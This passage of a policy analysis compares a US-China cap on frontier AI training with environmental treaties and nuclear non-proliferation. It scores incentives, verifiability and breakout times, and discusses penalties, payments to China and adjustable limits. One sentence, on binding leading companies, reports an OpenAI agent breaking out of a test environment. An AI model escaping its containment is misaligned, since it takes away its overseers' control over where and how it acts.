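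Finke, citing Epoch AI, says the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10^26 operations, about what it took to train Grok 4, and a party wants to train a model with ten times as much. A million H100s, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about two months. The table assumes that the four-month site has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and the gigawatt-scale site a million.

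| Starting position | Months to build | Months to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million chips ready to use | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No suitable site, builds the smaller one | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| No suitable site, builds the larger one | 12 | 2 | 14 |

The larger site takes three times as long to build but produces the model nine months sooner. Construction times matter much less for a country that already has the chips. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, so it could in principle reassign a fifth of them, though they aren't all in one place. Chinese companies have perhaps 2 million in total, divided among many owners and sites.

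These totals are lower limits on breakout time, because finishing a model isn't the same as gaining a decisive advantage from it. They also assume that the party begins preparing only when it leaves, though it could spend the years under the cap building ordinary data centres and improving its algorithms.

The other side can respond, however. Suppose the cheater needs T₁ months to train the larger model, and the other side takes m months to notice, r months to decide what to do and T₂ months to train its own. The cheater's lead is

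m + r + T₂ − T₁

If both sides have the same breakout time, T₁ and T₂ cancel, and the lead equals the delay in noticing and deciding. A short breakout time therefore makes cheating quicker but also makes catching up easier. The problem arises when these times differ. Suppose the United States needs two months, and China needs six because it has to gather enough chips first. If noticing takes three months and deciding takes one, an American violation gives the United States an eight-month lead (3 + 1 + 6 − 2), while a Chinese violation gives China no lead (3 + 1 + 2 − 6 = 0). China would have much more to fear from a broken promise, even if both governments were equally likely to break theirs.

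A longer breakout time still helps both, because it gives the other side a better chance to discover the violation and threaten penalties before training finishes.

Nobody knows whether an eight-month lead would be permanent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and didn't turn that into lasting control over the Soviet Union. AI leads have also been temporary so far, with Chinese models usually catching up in months. But a lead in AI that builds better AI could grow. If capability doubles every three months, an eight-month lead is a sixfold difference, and the leader might use that advantage to sabotage its rival's work. The sub-score for broken commitments is 3, with a range from 1 to 4, which makes it the least certain number in the comparison.

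### The sub-scores and the combined score

| Problem | Harm | Spread of capability | Broken commitment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Acid rain | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bluefin tuna | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Climate change | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AI restraint | 4 (range 3 to 4) | 4 (range 3 to 4) | 3 (range 1 to 4) | 4 (range 3 to 4) |

AI and climate change have the same combined score, but AI is harder on the other two sub-scores. A country that breaks an AI agreement may gain a lead that its rivals never recover from, which isn't true of breaking a climate pledge. Averaging the sub-scores would show this difference, but it would also let the ease of breaking up a fishing fleet offset the loss of a fish stock.

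### Does irreversibility make cooperation harder?

A higher score is supposed to mean harder cooperation, but irreversible harm can also be a good reason to act early. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when harm is permanent and people expect to learn more about it. Suppose a new chemical would earn $10 million a year for six years but has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and scientists will know whether it is after a year. If the harm can be cleaned up for $20 million, selling at once and stopping if the chemical proves harmful earns $46 million on average, while waiting a year earns $40 million. If the harm is permanent and costs $200 million, selling at once earns only $10 million on average, so it is better to wait.

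The chemical company has no rival that might use the waiting time to win permanently. The payoffs from the incongruity score can include one. At first, winning the AI race was worth 10, losing it cost 10, and a disaster cost each country 90. Suppose that making an outcome permanent doubles its value or cost:

| What is permanent | Chance of disaster at which building alone stops paying | Trust needed for restraint to pay, at a 20 percent chance of disaster |
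|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 44% |
| Only the disaster | 5% | 22% |
| Only the winner's lead | 18% | 89% |
| Both | 10% | 44% |

The last column shows how likely the rival must be to keep its promise for restraint to be worthwhile. A permanent disaster makes restraint attractive at a lower level of danger and with less trust, while a permanent lead means restraint requires more of both. If permanence increases the weight of the disaster and the lead by the same factor, the effects cancel exactly. The result depends on which outcome governments believe is more permanent, and how strongly. A government that cares about relative gains will give the shared disaster less weight, so the lead is more likely to dominate its decision.

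Permanent harm also removes the chance to start with a weak agreement and correct it later, which was essential to the ozone regime's success. Within five years, governments strengthened the 1987 agreement from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out, and they are still correcting it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties adopted 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, having already phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

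One of the treaty's early mistakes is still causing damage. Governments exempted chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because experts thought that only about 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 percent and report that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 (*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*). If nothing changes, ozone-depleting chlorine outside the polar regions will return to its 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. The forecast had already slipped from 2049 to 2066, partly because of better estimates of how long the gases last (University of Maryland, *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*). The seven-year delay is serious, but governments can still fix the exemption,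 and the ozone layer will recover.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could make a similar mistake by exempting the use of existing models for AI research. The ozone negotiators took three years to agree on their first major revision. If AI capability doubled every six months under a weak limit, it would grow 64-fold in that time and might pass the dangerous level before anyone corrected the text. A weak start is safe only if the dangerous level is still far away, and nobody knows whether it is. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and AI to speed up its own development, which could also make a later agreement harder to reach.

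Irreversibility would make cooperation easier if both governments believed that a disaster would be permanent but a lead in AI would not, and if they could agree on a strict limit at the first attempt. Neither condition holds in December 2026. American leaders describe the lead as the thing they must not lose, and the two governments have so far agreed only to talk and to report accidents. For now, the score of 4 indicates harder cooperation, but it could come to indicate easier cooperation if both governments feared losing control of AI more than losing the race.

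## Adding up the scores: is AI more malign than every environmental precedent?

AI restraint is the most malign of the five problems under most ways of combining the scores. It is clearly harder than bluefin tuna, acid rain and ozone. Climate change comes closer, and a reader who disagrees with several of the scores could reasonably rank it as the most malign.

| Dimension | Ozone | Acid rain | Bluefin tuna | Climate change | AI restraint |
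|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff incongruity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 (range 3 to 4) |
| Cost asymmetry | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 (range 3 to 4) |
| Concentration of gains | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 (range 3 to 4) |
| Verifiability | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 (range 3 to 4) |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 (range 3 to 4) |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 (range 3 to 4) |

Under the current scores, AI is as hard as climate change on cost asymmetry, verifiability and reversibility, and harder on every other dimension. So no choice of weights can make climate change the harder problem overall, as long as a higher score means harder cooperation.

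### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest method is to add up the six scores, but a sum lets easy dimensions offset impossible ones. Suppose two rivals would each gain by cheating and neither could ever catch the other, but the problem was otherwise as easy as possible. The problem would score 12 (two 4s and four 1s), below ozone's 14, even though any agreement would be unlikely to last.

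Using only each problem's worst score avoids this. But the scale has only four levels, so this method hardly separates the problems. It also gives AI, which has four 4s, the same score as climate change, which has one.

The remaining method multiplies malignancy by uncertainty. The malignancy score follows Breitmeier and colleagues, who calculated theirs from the Oslo-Seattle codes. They started with the type of problem, scored from 1 to 4, and added asymmetry and cumulative cleavages only if the type was 3 or 4. Presumably unequal costs matter less when restraint is mostly in each party's interest anyway. The score here uses incongruity in place of the type of problem and leaves cleavages for a separate test. AI scores 4 for incongruity and 3 for asymmetry, so its malignancy is 7, which gives 28 when multiplied by its uncertainty score of 4. Acid rain's malignancy is 2, because its incongruity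 is too low for asymmetry to count.

| Method | Ozone | Acid rain | Bluefin tuna | Climate change | AI restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 14 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 22 (range 18 to 24) |
| Worst score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (range 3 to 4) |
| Malignancy × uncertainty | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 28 (range 18 to 32) |

Even adding ranks is dubious, so 28 against 12 doesn't mean that AI is more than twice as hard as climate change. But we can check whether a problem is both malign and poorly understood, which is the idea behind the multiplication, without any arithmetic. If we require at least a 3 on both incongruity and uncertainty, AI is the only one of the five that qualifies, and it does so even at the bottom of its ranges. Climate change and bluefin were also malign, but they were fairly well understood. Acid rain was poorly understood but not very malign.

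### The evidence for multiplying

The Oslo-Seattle researchers studied 14 regimes. That is too few for statistical analysis, so they split them into components and into phases before and after major changes. This gave them 44 cases, 37 of which they could use to study effectiveness.

Breitmeier and colleagues found that malignancy was not critical by itself, although they had expected regimes to do worse on malign problems. Most of the damage came when a problem was malign and the parties also understood it poorly, a combination the researchers call "lethal". Good knowledge made malignancy much less harmful.

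Underdal put the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour at nineteen to one, or 95 percent, when a regime with high capacity takes on a fairly well understood problem that isn't malign, and at one to eight, or 11 percent, when a regime with low capacity takes on a malign problem with high uncertainty. Capacity covers the institutional setting, the distribution of power and the skill and energy of leaders, so part of the gap comes from the regime rather than the problem. A US-China limit on training would start near the bad end on all three counts, since it would have no established institution and either country could block any decision.

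In the Magdeburg experiments, knowing the threshold changed the players' incentives, which suggests why the two factors might interact. Multiplying their scores is meant to capture that interaction.

Breitmeier and colleagues also calculated partial correlations for both databases. A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together while a third is held constant, on a scale from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1. They held the other features constant one at a time, and the table gives the averages. Negative numbers mean regimes did worse as uncertainty or malignancy rose.

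| Database and measure of success | Uncertainty | Malignancy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 | 29–35 |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem solved | −0.31 | −0.12 | 29–35 |
| International Regimes Database: compliance due to the regime | −0.30 | −0.27 | 75–129 |
| International Regimes Database: improvement due to the regime | −0.20 | −0.31 | 75–129 |

In the Oslo-Seattle data, uncertainty looks about three times as important as malignancy. In the International Regimes Database, the two matter about equally for compliance, and malignancy matters more for improving the problem itself. (One of the Oslo-Seattle figures is probably a misprint, because the published range for malignancy and behaviour, −0.02 to −0.09, doesn't contain its own average of −0.11.)

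The samples are too small to settle whether malignancy or uncertainty matters more. By a rough calculation, the correlation of −0.11 for malignancy in 32 cases is compatible with a true value from −0.45 to +0.25, and the correlation of −0.36 for uncertainty with one from −0.63 to just below zero. These ranges overlap so much that malignancy could easily matter as much as uncertainty.

Even these margins are too narrow, because the cases aren't independent. Phases of the same regime have the same members and much of the same history. In the International Regimes Database, two experts' codes for the same part of a regime count as two cases. If the second expert's codes added no information, 100 cases would be equivalent to about 50, and the range around −0.27 would run from −0.51 to just above zero.

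The correlations also measure each feature separately, so they can't show whether the two features make each other worse. Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for this interaction in the International Regimes Database. They found a similar but weaker one in how much the problem improved, and none in compliance.

Their regressions are somewhat more encouraging. In the International Regimes Database, neither uncertainty nor malignancy alone had a statistically significant effect on a regime's contribution to improving the problem. When the researchers combined the two into one variable, it had a significant effect in all four models that included it. In the simplest of these, each step up the combined scale cut the odds of success by about 63 percent. The combined variable also had a negative effect in every Oslo-Seattle model, but the effect was never significant. This is fairly good evidence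 that the two features do harm together, but it doesn't show that the harm is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Both databases also leave out every problem for which states never created a regime. If the most malign problems are missing because states couldn't agree on one, the data will understate the harm malignancy does. This matters for AI, which doesn't have a regime yet.

Multiplying is still the best supported of the three methods, though the evidence for it is thin. A prominent critic of single scores has also come to accept multiplying. Mitchell and Underdal, writing with colleagues, accept that institutions are less likely to work on malign problems and may fail completely if knowledge is weak.

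The four precedents roughly fit the ranking. Miles (2002) lists ozone among the effective regimes and acid rain among those with mixed results. Helm and Sprinz likewise found, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, that two European air pollution treaties helped but fell well short of the best possible result. Mitchell and colleagues consider the climate regime far less effective than the ozone regime. But the plain sum also puts ozone near the bottom and climate change at the top, so four cases can't show which method is best. Miles also reports that environmental regimes did better than the project's model predicted, so scores like these may be too pessimistic.

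### How easily the ranking changes

AI's ranges all run from 3 to 4, so its total is at least 18, one point more than climate change's. Bluefin, acid rain and ozone never score above 3, so AI is at least as hard as they are on every dimension, even at the bottom of its ranges.

Climate change scores as more malign than AI if reversibility gets more weight than concentration of gains and uncertainty combined. With AI scored at 3 throughout, climate change is a point easier on each of those two criteria and a point harder on reversibility. Such a weighting is difficult to justify, since permanent harm can also give governments a reason to cooperate early.

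The top anchors for cost asymmetry and concentration of gains are suspect because they could have been written with AI in mind. Without those two dimensions, AI still scores higher than climate change, 15 to 12, but the two tie at 12 if AI is scored at the bottom of its ranges. More uncertainty or less reversibility also may not always make cooperation harder. Leaving out uncertainty reduces AI's lead from five points to three (18 to 15), while leaving out reversibility keeps it at five (18 to 13).

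A more serious challenge comes from the second reading of concentration, which scores how many companies or people a limit would have to bind. On that reading, AI scores 2 and climate change 4, so AI's lead shrinks to one point, 20 to 19. If one of AI's remaining 4s should be a 3, the two problems tie.

AI may be the hardest of the five problems to reach an agreement on, because the companies' influence matters most at that stage. Their small number helps most once there is an agreement, so AI may not be the hardest to regulate.

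The table shows when AI ranks above its two closest rivals in incongruity. "All 3s" means AI is at the bottom of every range.

| Method | AI and bluefin tuna | AI and climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | AI is always higher. | AI is higher. They tie if AI has all 3s and climate change gets a 4 for cost asymmetry. |
| Plain sum, second reading of concentration | AI is always higher. | AI is higher by one point. Climate change is higher if AI loses two points or more. |
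| Worst score | AI is higher, but they tie if AI has all 3s. | They tie, but climate change is higher if AI has all 3s. |
| Malignancy × uncertainty | AI is always higher. | AI is higher. They tie if AI has all 3s and climate change gets a 3 for uncertainty. |

Climate change's score of 2 for uncertainty probably understates the difficulty, so a coder might raise it to 3. If the coder also gave climate change a 4 for cost asymmetry, its multiplied score would be 21, above AI's minimum of 18.

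Multiplication makes the incongruity scores especially important, so it helps to check them another way. Helm and Sprinz mention an "index of tragedy", devised by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, which roughly measures how malign a problem is. It compares what states would do on their own with what would be best for all of them:

index = (best joint cut − cut made without cooperation) / best joint cut

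If the best joint cut is 60 percent and states would cut 15 percent without cooperating, the index is 0.75. An index of 0 means cooperation adds nothing, and 1 means no state would cut anything alone.

This rough estimate assumes that each further cut costs steadily more, so a selfish country cuts in proportion to its own share of the damage. The United States bore 7 to 23 percent of climate damage, which gives an index between 0.77 and 0.93. About a third of Britain's sulphur fell at home, which gives 0.67. For ozone, the American index would be close to 0, because deep cuts were worth their cost to the United States even if it acted alone. The indices rank the three problems in the same order as the incongruity scores.

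AI is harder to place on this scale because in the simple race model a state either builds the dangerous system or doesn't. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, both states build when neither should, and the index is 1. At 20 percent, the index is 0 if the states trust each other and 1 if they don't. AI's score therefore depends largely on what the two governments believe about the danger and each other, whereas acid rain's depended on the wind. New evidence of danger could lower AI's score quickly.

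### A narrow ban instead of a training limit

The high total belongs to a limit on frontier training that lasts several years. The lowest rung of Amodei's ladder, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, is a much easier problem. These are quick scores for a US-China agreement to keep companies from offering models that can design dangerous pathogens:

| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
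| Payoff incongruity | 1 | Each government wants to keep such models from terrorists, whatever the other does. |
| Cost asymmetry | 2 | The ban would cost China more, because its companies release more open-weight models and can't control them afterwards. |
| Concentration of gains | 2 | Few companies would lose much, though some developers of biology models would. |
| Verifiability | 3 | Testers would need access to the models. |
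| Uncertainty | 2 | The danger and the remedy are fairly clear, but it is difficult to say when a model becomes capable enough. |
| Reversibility | 4 | Nobody can recall a downloaded model or undo a pandemic. |

The total is 14, the same as for ozone and bluefin and three points below climate change. Multiplying malignancy by uncertainty gives only 2, the lowest result. The worst score is still 4, which shows that that method reveals little about the willingness to cooperate.

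The incongruity score applies only if neither government wants the pathogens for itself. If each suspected the other of running a secret weapons programme, incongruity and verifiability could both rise to 4, since a military laboratory could use a banned model without outsiders noticing. The total would then be 18, one point more than climate change. A ban aimed at companies and terrorists is therefore much easier than one aimed at the two states' own weapons programmes.

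### When the same two countries disagree about everything else

The scores so far leave out cumulative cleavages, meaning disputes that all divide the same parties. The United States and China are also at odds over trade, Taiwan, advanced chips and military power in the Pacific. Disputes between only two parties are nearly always cumulative, because the two are on opposite sides each time, so a better test is whether each has something the other wants.

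The United States and China have things to trade. China wants advanced chips, and it processes most of the world's rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need. In 2025 the two governments eased some export restrictions on each other as part of a truce. But many possible trades would also affect the military balance, so a concession that eases one dispute can worsen another. Chips that China received in return for slowing its AI development could help its armed forces, and rare earths go into American missiles.

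The disputes also disrupt each other. For example, the new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A crisis over Taiwan could end the AI talks even if both governments still wanted a limit.

On a scale from 1 to 4, AI gets a 3 for cleavages, with a range of 3 to 4. A 4 would mean that the two governments could no longer settle one issue while fighting over another, but the September summit produced agreements on several subjects despite the disputes. Climate change gets a 2. Rich and poor countries often opposed each other on trade and aid as well, but oil exporters and small island states, most of them developing countries, wanted very different things from the Paris talks. Bluefin gets a 1 because the quarrels over quotas had little to do with other disputes. Ozone and acid rain don't need a score because the Oslo-Seattle formula adds the cleavage score only for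 problems that are already malign.

Including cleavages raises the product of malignancy and uncertainty from 28 to 40 for AI, from 12 to 16 for climate change, and from 10 to 12 for bluefin. The order stays the same, but AI's lead is more secure. With AI at the bottom of its ranges and climate change at 3 for uncertainty, AI now leads climate change 27 to 24, whereas the two tied before.

### What a single total hides

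Mitchell's objection to single ratings applies to these totals too, because problems with the same total can need different treaties. Ozone and bluefin both have 14 points but were difficult for different reasons. Bluefin scored highest on incongruity and verifiability, so ICCAT needed inspectors and penalties. Ozone scored highest on concentration of gains and reversibility, so negotiators needed to win over a few producers and act early.

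Mitchell shows how considering a problem's features separately supports predictions that a total score cannot. States tend to rely on sanctions when all the parties cause a problem and all suffer from it, as in a fishery, but they tend to offer rewards when an upstream country causes it and a downstream one suffers. In both cases, they will monitor each other more carefully than when they only need to agree on a common standard, such as a radio frequency.

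Underdal knew that a single rating was simple and defended it on empirical grounds. The practical case for it is also good, because 37 cases are too few to separate the effects of sixteen features of a problem. A total shows whether AI restraint is harder than the precedents, but it doesn't show what to do about it, so designers should use the six separate scores.

Mitchell's other objection, that the structure of a problem also shapes the treaty, is harder to answer. Suppose a malign problem makes governments insist on unanimous decisions, and unanimity then makes the regime weak. A researcher who holds the decision rule constant will not count that weakness as an effect of malignancy. Breitmeier and colleagues held decision rules constant in some of their calculations, so malignancy may do more harm than their correlations suggest. That would strengthen the case for worrying about AI's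 incongruity score, but weaken the evidence that uncertainty makes malignancy dangerous.

Mitchell believes that negotiators have real choices and that the problem doesn't completely determine the treaty. States have written eight multilateral agreements on high-seas tuna, all for fairly similar problems, and have tried quotas, minimum sizes, closed seasons and limits on fishing effort. If similar problems can lead to such different rules, a high score for AI doesn't determine what an agreement will look like.

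Mitchell recommends comparing problems that resemble each other, which is awkward for a comparison of AI with fish.

### Should AI be compared with arms control instead?

A contest between two military powers has more in common with arms control than with acid rain. Breitmeier and colleagues accept that theories of cooperation may not carry over between fields. Collective-action models have worked fairly well for the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights.

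The Oslo-Seattle researchers included one security regime among their 14 cases. Miles wrote the chapter on nuclear non-proliferation from 1945 to 1995, and the project used the same codebook for it as for whaling or the ozone layer. In the book's summary, Miles sorts the other 13 regimes into effective, mixed and ineffective, but leaves this one out. Its chapter comes directly after the mixed cases and before the ineffective ones, so the verdict was probably "mixed".

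The regime's later record is mixed as well. *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig, 2019) points out that few states had nuclear weapons 50 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and that South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given theirs up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. North Korea, however, started its weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty, then withdrew and built an arsenal. *Nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons regimes* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that all three regimes have had a significant impact, although earlier researchers thought security regimes were difficult to establish.

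On the same anchors, non-proliferation as it looked in 1968 gets a 4 for incongruity, because rivals such as India and Pakistan each feared being the only one without a bomb. Cost asymmetry gets a 4, because stopping the spread would leave most states permanently behind the five that already had nuclear weapons. Concentration of gains and reversibility also get 4s. Verifiability gets a 3, because detecting diverted nuclear material required on-site inspectors. Uncertainty gets only a 1. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, a bomb needed a known amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, and controlling those materials would make bombs harder to build.

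The spread of nuclear weapons has a plain sum of 20, between climate change and AI. Its malignancy times uncertainty is only 8, less than for bluefin. That seems too low, since nobody would call it an easier problem than overfishing, and it shows that multiplying by an uncertainty score of 1 can almost erase bad incentives from the result. But the plain sum implies a worse record than the nonproliferation regime achieved, so the true difficulty is probably somewhere between the two. One case scored decades later can't prove much, but it suggests that a very malign problem can be manageable if governments understand it well. If AI's uncertainty fell from 4 to 1 and nothing else changed, its multiplied score would fall from 28 to 7.

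The parallel has an important limit. Siracusa observes in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* that Washington and Moscow built the foundations of the regime without curbing their own rivalry. They agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, and bribed or threatened some of their allies into signing the treaty, while both kept building more weapons. A limit on frontier training would instead restrain the two leaders, and neither the United States nor China can pressure the other as the superpowers pressured their allies.

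Non-proliferation is therefore a better precedent for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. The closest precedents for a training limit are the treaties in which Washington and Moscow capped their own missiles. Neither the Oslo-Seattle project nor the International Regimes Database includes those treaties as separate cases, so we can infer little about such agreements from the two databases' odds of success.

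## What the scores imply for the design of an agreement

A treaty can change what the United States and China each gain by cheating, who bears the costs, and how much both know about the danger, though no treaty will end their rivalry. Negotiators of earlier treaties have tried rules of all three kinds.

### Penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol dealt with payoff incongruity in two ways. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no country had to hold back almost alone. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying refrigerators and car air conditioners containing CFCs from those countries. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992, partly to keep its markets.

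Other countries believed these threats because the members lost little by carrying them out. A country that refused foreign CFCs also protected its own chemical companies.

The race payoffs give a rough idea of the penalty AI would need. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, a state that builds while its rival holds back gains 5. If cheating has a 90 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed about 5.6 to remove that gain, which is more than half of what winning the race is worth. Even then, a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too (−4.5) than by holding back (−14), so the penalty only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A minimum participation rule helps with the remaining worry that the rival will build. With two parties, the rule can simply be that neither has to stop until both have passed laws that bind their companies.

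A penalty that large is hard to find. The United States could withhold chips and China could withhold rare earths, but each would hurt its own exporters, and a country that has already won the race may not care about the penalty. Benefits that arrive in instalments are safer than a punishment threatened for later, because a government can stop the next instalment as soon as it suspects a violation.

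Wagman, who once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, wants cheating to be detectable and to leave cheaters worse off than if they had complied. The task force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Chip makers and cloud companies could treat countries outside an AI agreement the same way. This would put more pressure on smaller countries than on the United States or China.

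### What has worked in other treaties

The largest review of the evidence, published by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, also supports penalties. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on it, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier calls it the first study of its kind.

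*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. In these fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

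That is bad news for anyone who hopes inspections will be enough. Without a penalty, cheating pays however good the inspectors are.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This seems to favour an agreement between two countries. But the review included only treaties with more than two members, so it leaves out the American-Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedents for a training limit.

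There are other reasons for caution. States may add penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep, in which case a study could wrongly attribute their compliance to the penalties. A statistical study also needs countries outside a treaty for comparison, which is difficult for the ozone treaty because every country joined.

Breitmeier and colleagues, who relied on experts' judgements of environmental regimes, give treaties more credit. In their databases, regimes did worse when states had bad incentives. They tended to do better when the rules were deep, meaning they required large changes, and when powerful states pressed for stronger rules rather than resisting them. The two bodies of research differ on how much environmental treaties achieve, but both suggest that states keep agreements when doing so is in their interest.

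No powerful state is pushing for limits on frontier AI. The United States pushed for limits on CFCs, but neither it nor China has proposed a limit on AI training, so most of the pressure comes from scientists and company executives. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that key groups may not take up the idea of pacing until a government calls it a priority, or at least a possibility.

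### Paying China or threatening it

Governments dealt with unequal costs in the ozone regime by setting up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries switch to substitutes. The fund was $160 million over three years, and governments promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined the regime. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Money is less likely to persuade a country that fears losing the AI race. Goldstein and Salib argued in an earlier essay that winning may bring military dominance no rival could challenge, while coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. They proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither country would then come second, but each would have to share its most valuable military technology with its main rival, which seems even harder than agreeing on a cap.

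In their newer proposal, Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. The obvious target is China's supply of computing power. China would then have to choose between slowing down with the United States and slowing down alone.

In the race model, throttling a rival could make the rival more willing to accept a mutual limit, but it could also make the government doing the throttling less willing. At a 3 percent chance of disaster and a 75 percent chance of an American win, a race is worth about −8 to China and +2 to the United States, while a mutual limit is worth 0. If throttling China raises the American chance to 90 percent, the race is worth about −10 to China and +5 to the United States. The chance of disaster then has to exceed about 8 percent, instead of 5, before the United States prefers a limit.

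China also has to believe that the throttling would end if it agreed to a limit. The November chip rule already restricts China's computing power, and Washington has not offered to lift it in exchange for restraint. Throttling would confirm the suspicions of Chinese experts who see a slowdown as containment. Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. A truce discourages both sides from such measures, but in September the two governments extended it by only two months beyond 10 November, according to Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026).

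The United States and China can at least bargain over AI and trade together. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that one summit produced an AI safety channel, a promise to keep working on tariff cuts and a Chinese commitment to buy American coal. The best approach is probably to offer China chips in instalments and threaten to stop them if it exceeds the agreed limit. Pressure without an offer would probably make the rivalry worse.

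### Binding the leading companies first

Only a few companies can train frontier models, so governments can start with them. The companies also benefit if the rules bind all of them at once. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest models because one of its agents had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

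But if the leading companies help to design the limits, they may write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez objected in September to a handful of labs in one country setting the limits for everyone. He runs a smaller competitor, but he has a point. Amodei wrote the ladder of possible agreements, and the main debate about how to measure progress is between the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

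The ozone regime had this problem too. Governments relied on engineers from the affected industries to judge which uses of a chemical were essential, and some industries held out for a long time. California's strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for the fumigant methyl bromide for about a decade after its 2005 phase-out.

Governments can reduce the danger by separating measurement from decisions. The companies have to supply data because nobody else has the models, but governments should choose the limit and employ the people who check it. The limit should also apply to an amount of computation rather than to named companies, so that Gomez's company, Cohere, could keep growing until it came near the limit.

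Gomez's criticism is much stronger against a freeze than against a shared cap, which would let smaller companies catch up.

No US-China agreement would fully answer his objection, though, because two countries would still set the limits for everyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets other states join the council that runs the agreement, but only later.

### Limiting what inspectors can see

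The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so in 1963 they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban ended most of the fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race. The United States carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

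An AI agreement could likewise start with very large training runs, but a recent disclosure makes this less attractive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. The Chinese AI news service 机器之心 reports the figure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at the level of Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 operations, would not have stopped any of those models.

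A lower cap would restrict more models but would be harder to check. The table shows how long a secret site would need to reach a cap, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Size of the training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 4 months | 12 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 operations | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 16 years | 19 months | 2 months |

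Intelligence agencies might miss a site with 1,000 chips. A cap at 10^26 would still be fairly safe, because such a site would need three years to exceed it, but the site could exceed a cap at 10^25 in four months. The verifiability score may therefore need to be 4 instead of 3 for a cap low enough to bind most of today's best models.

Negotiators could start with a high cap and a register of large sites, then lower the cap as inspectors gain experience and better devices become available. Scher and colleagues also include a staged version of their much stricter agreement. But the first stage could just move the activity elsewhere, as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground. If the cap covered only one part of training, for example, companies would put more computation into the rest.

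### Limits that can move

The ozone negotiators didn't know how deep the cuts would have to be, so they made the limits easy to change. Scientists had to review the evidence at least every four years. If the members couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change bound every member after six months and didn't need new ratification.

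In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where to set it, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

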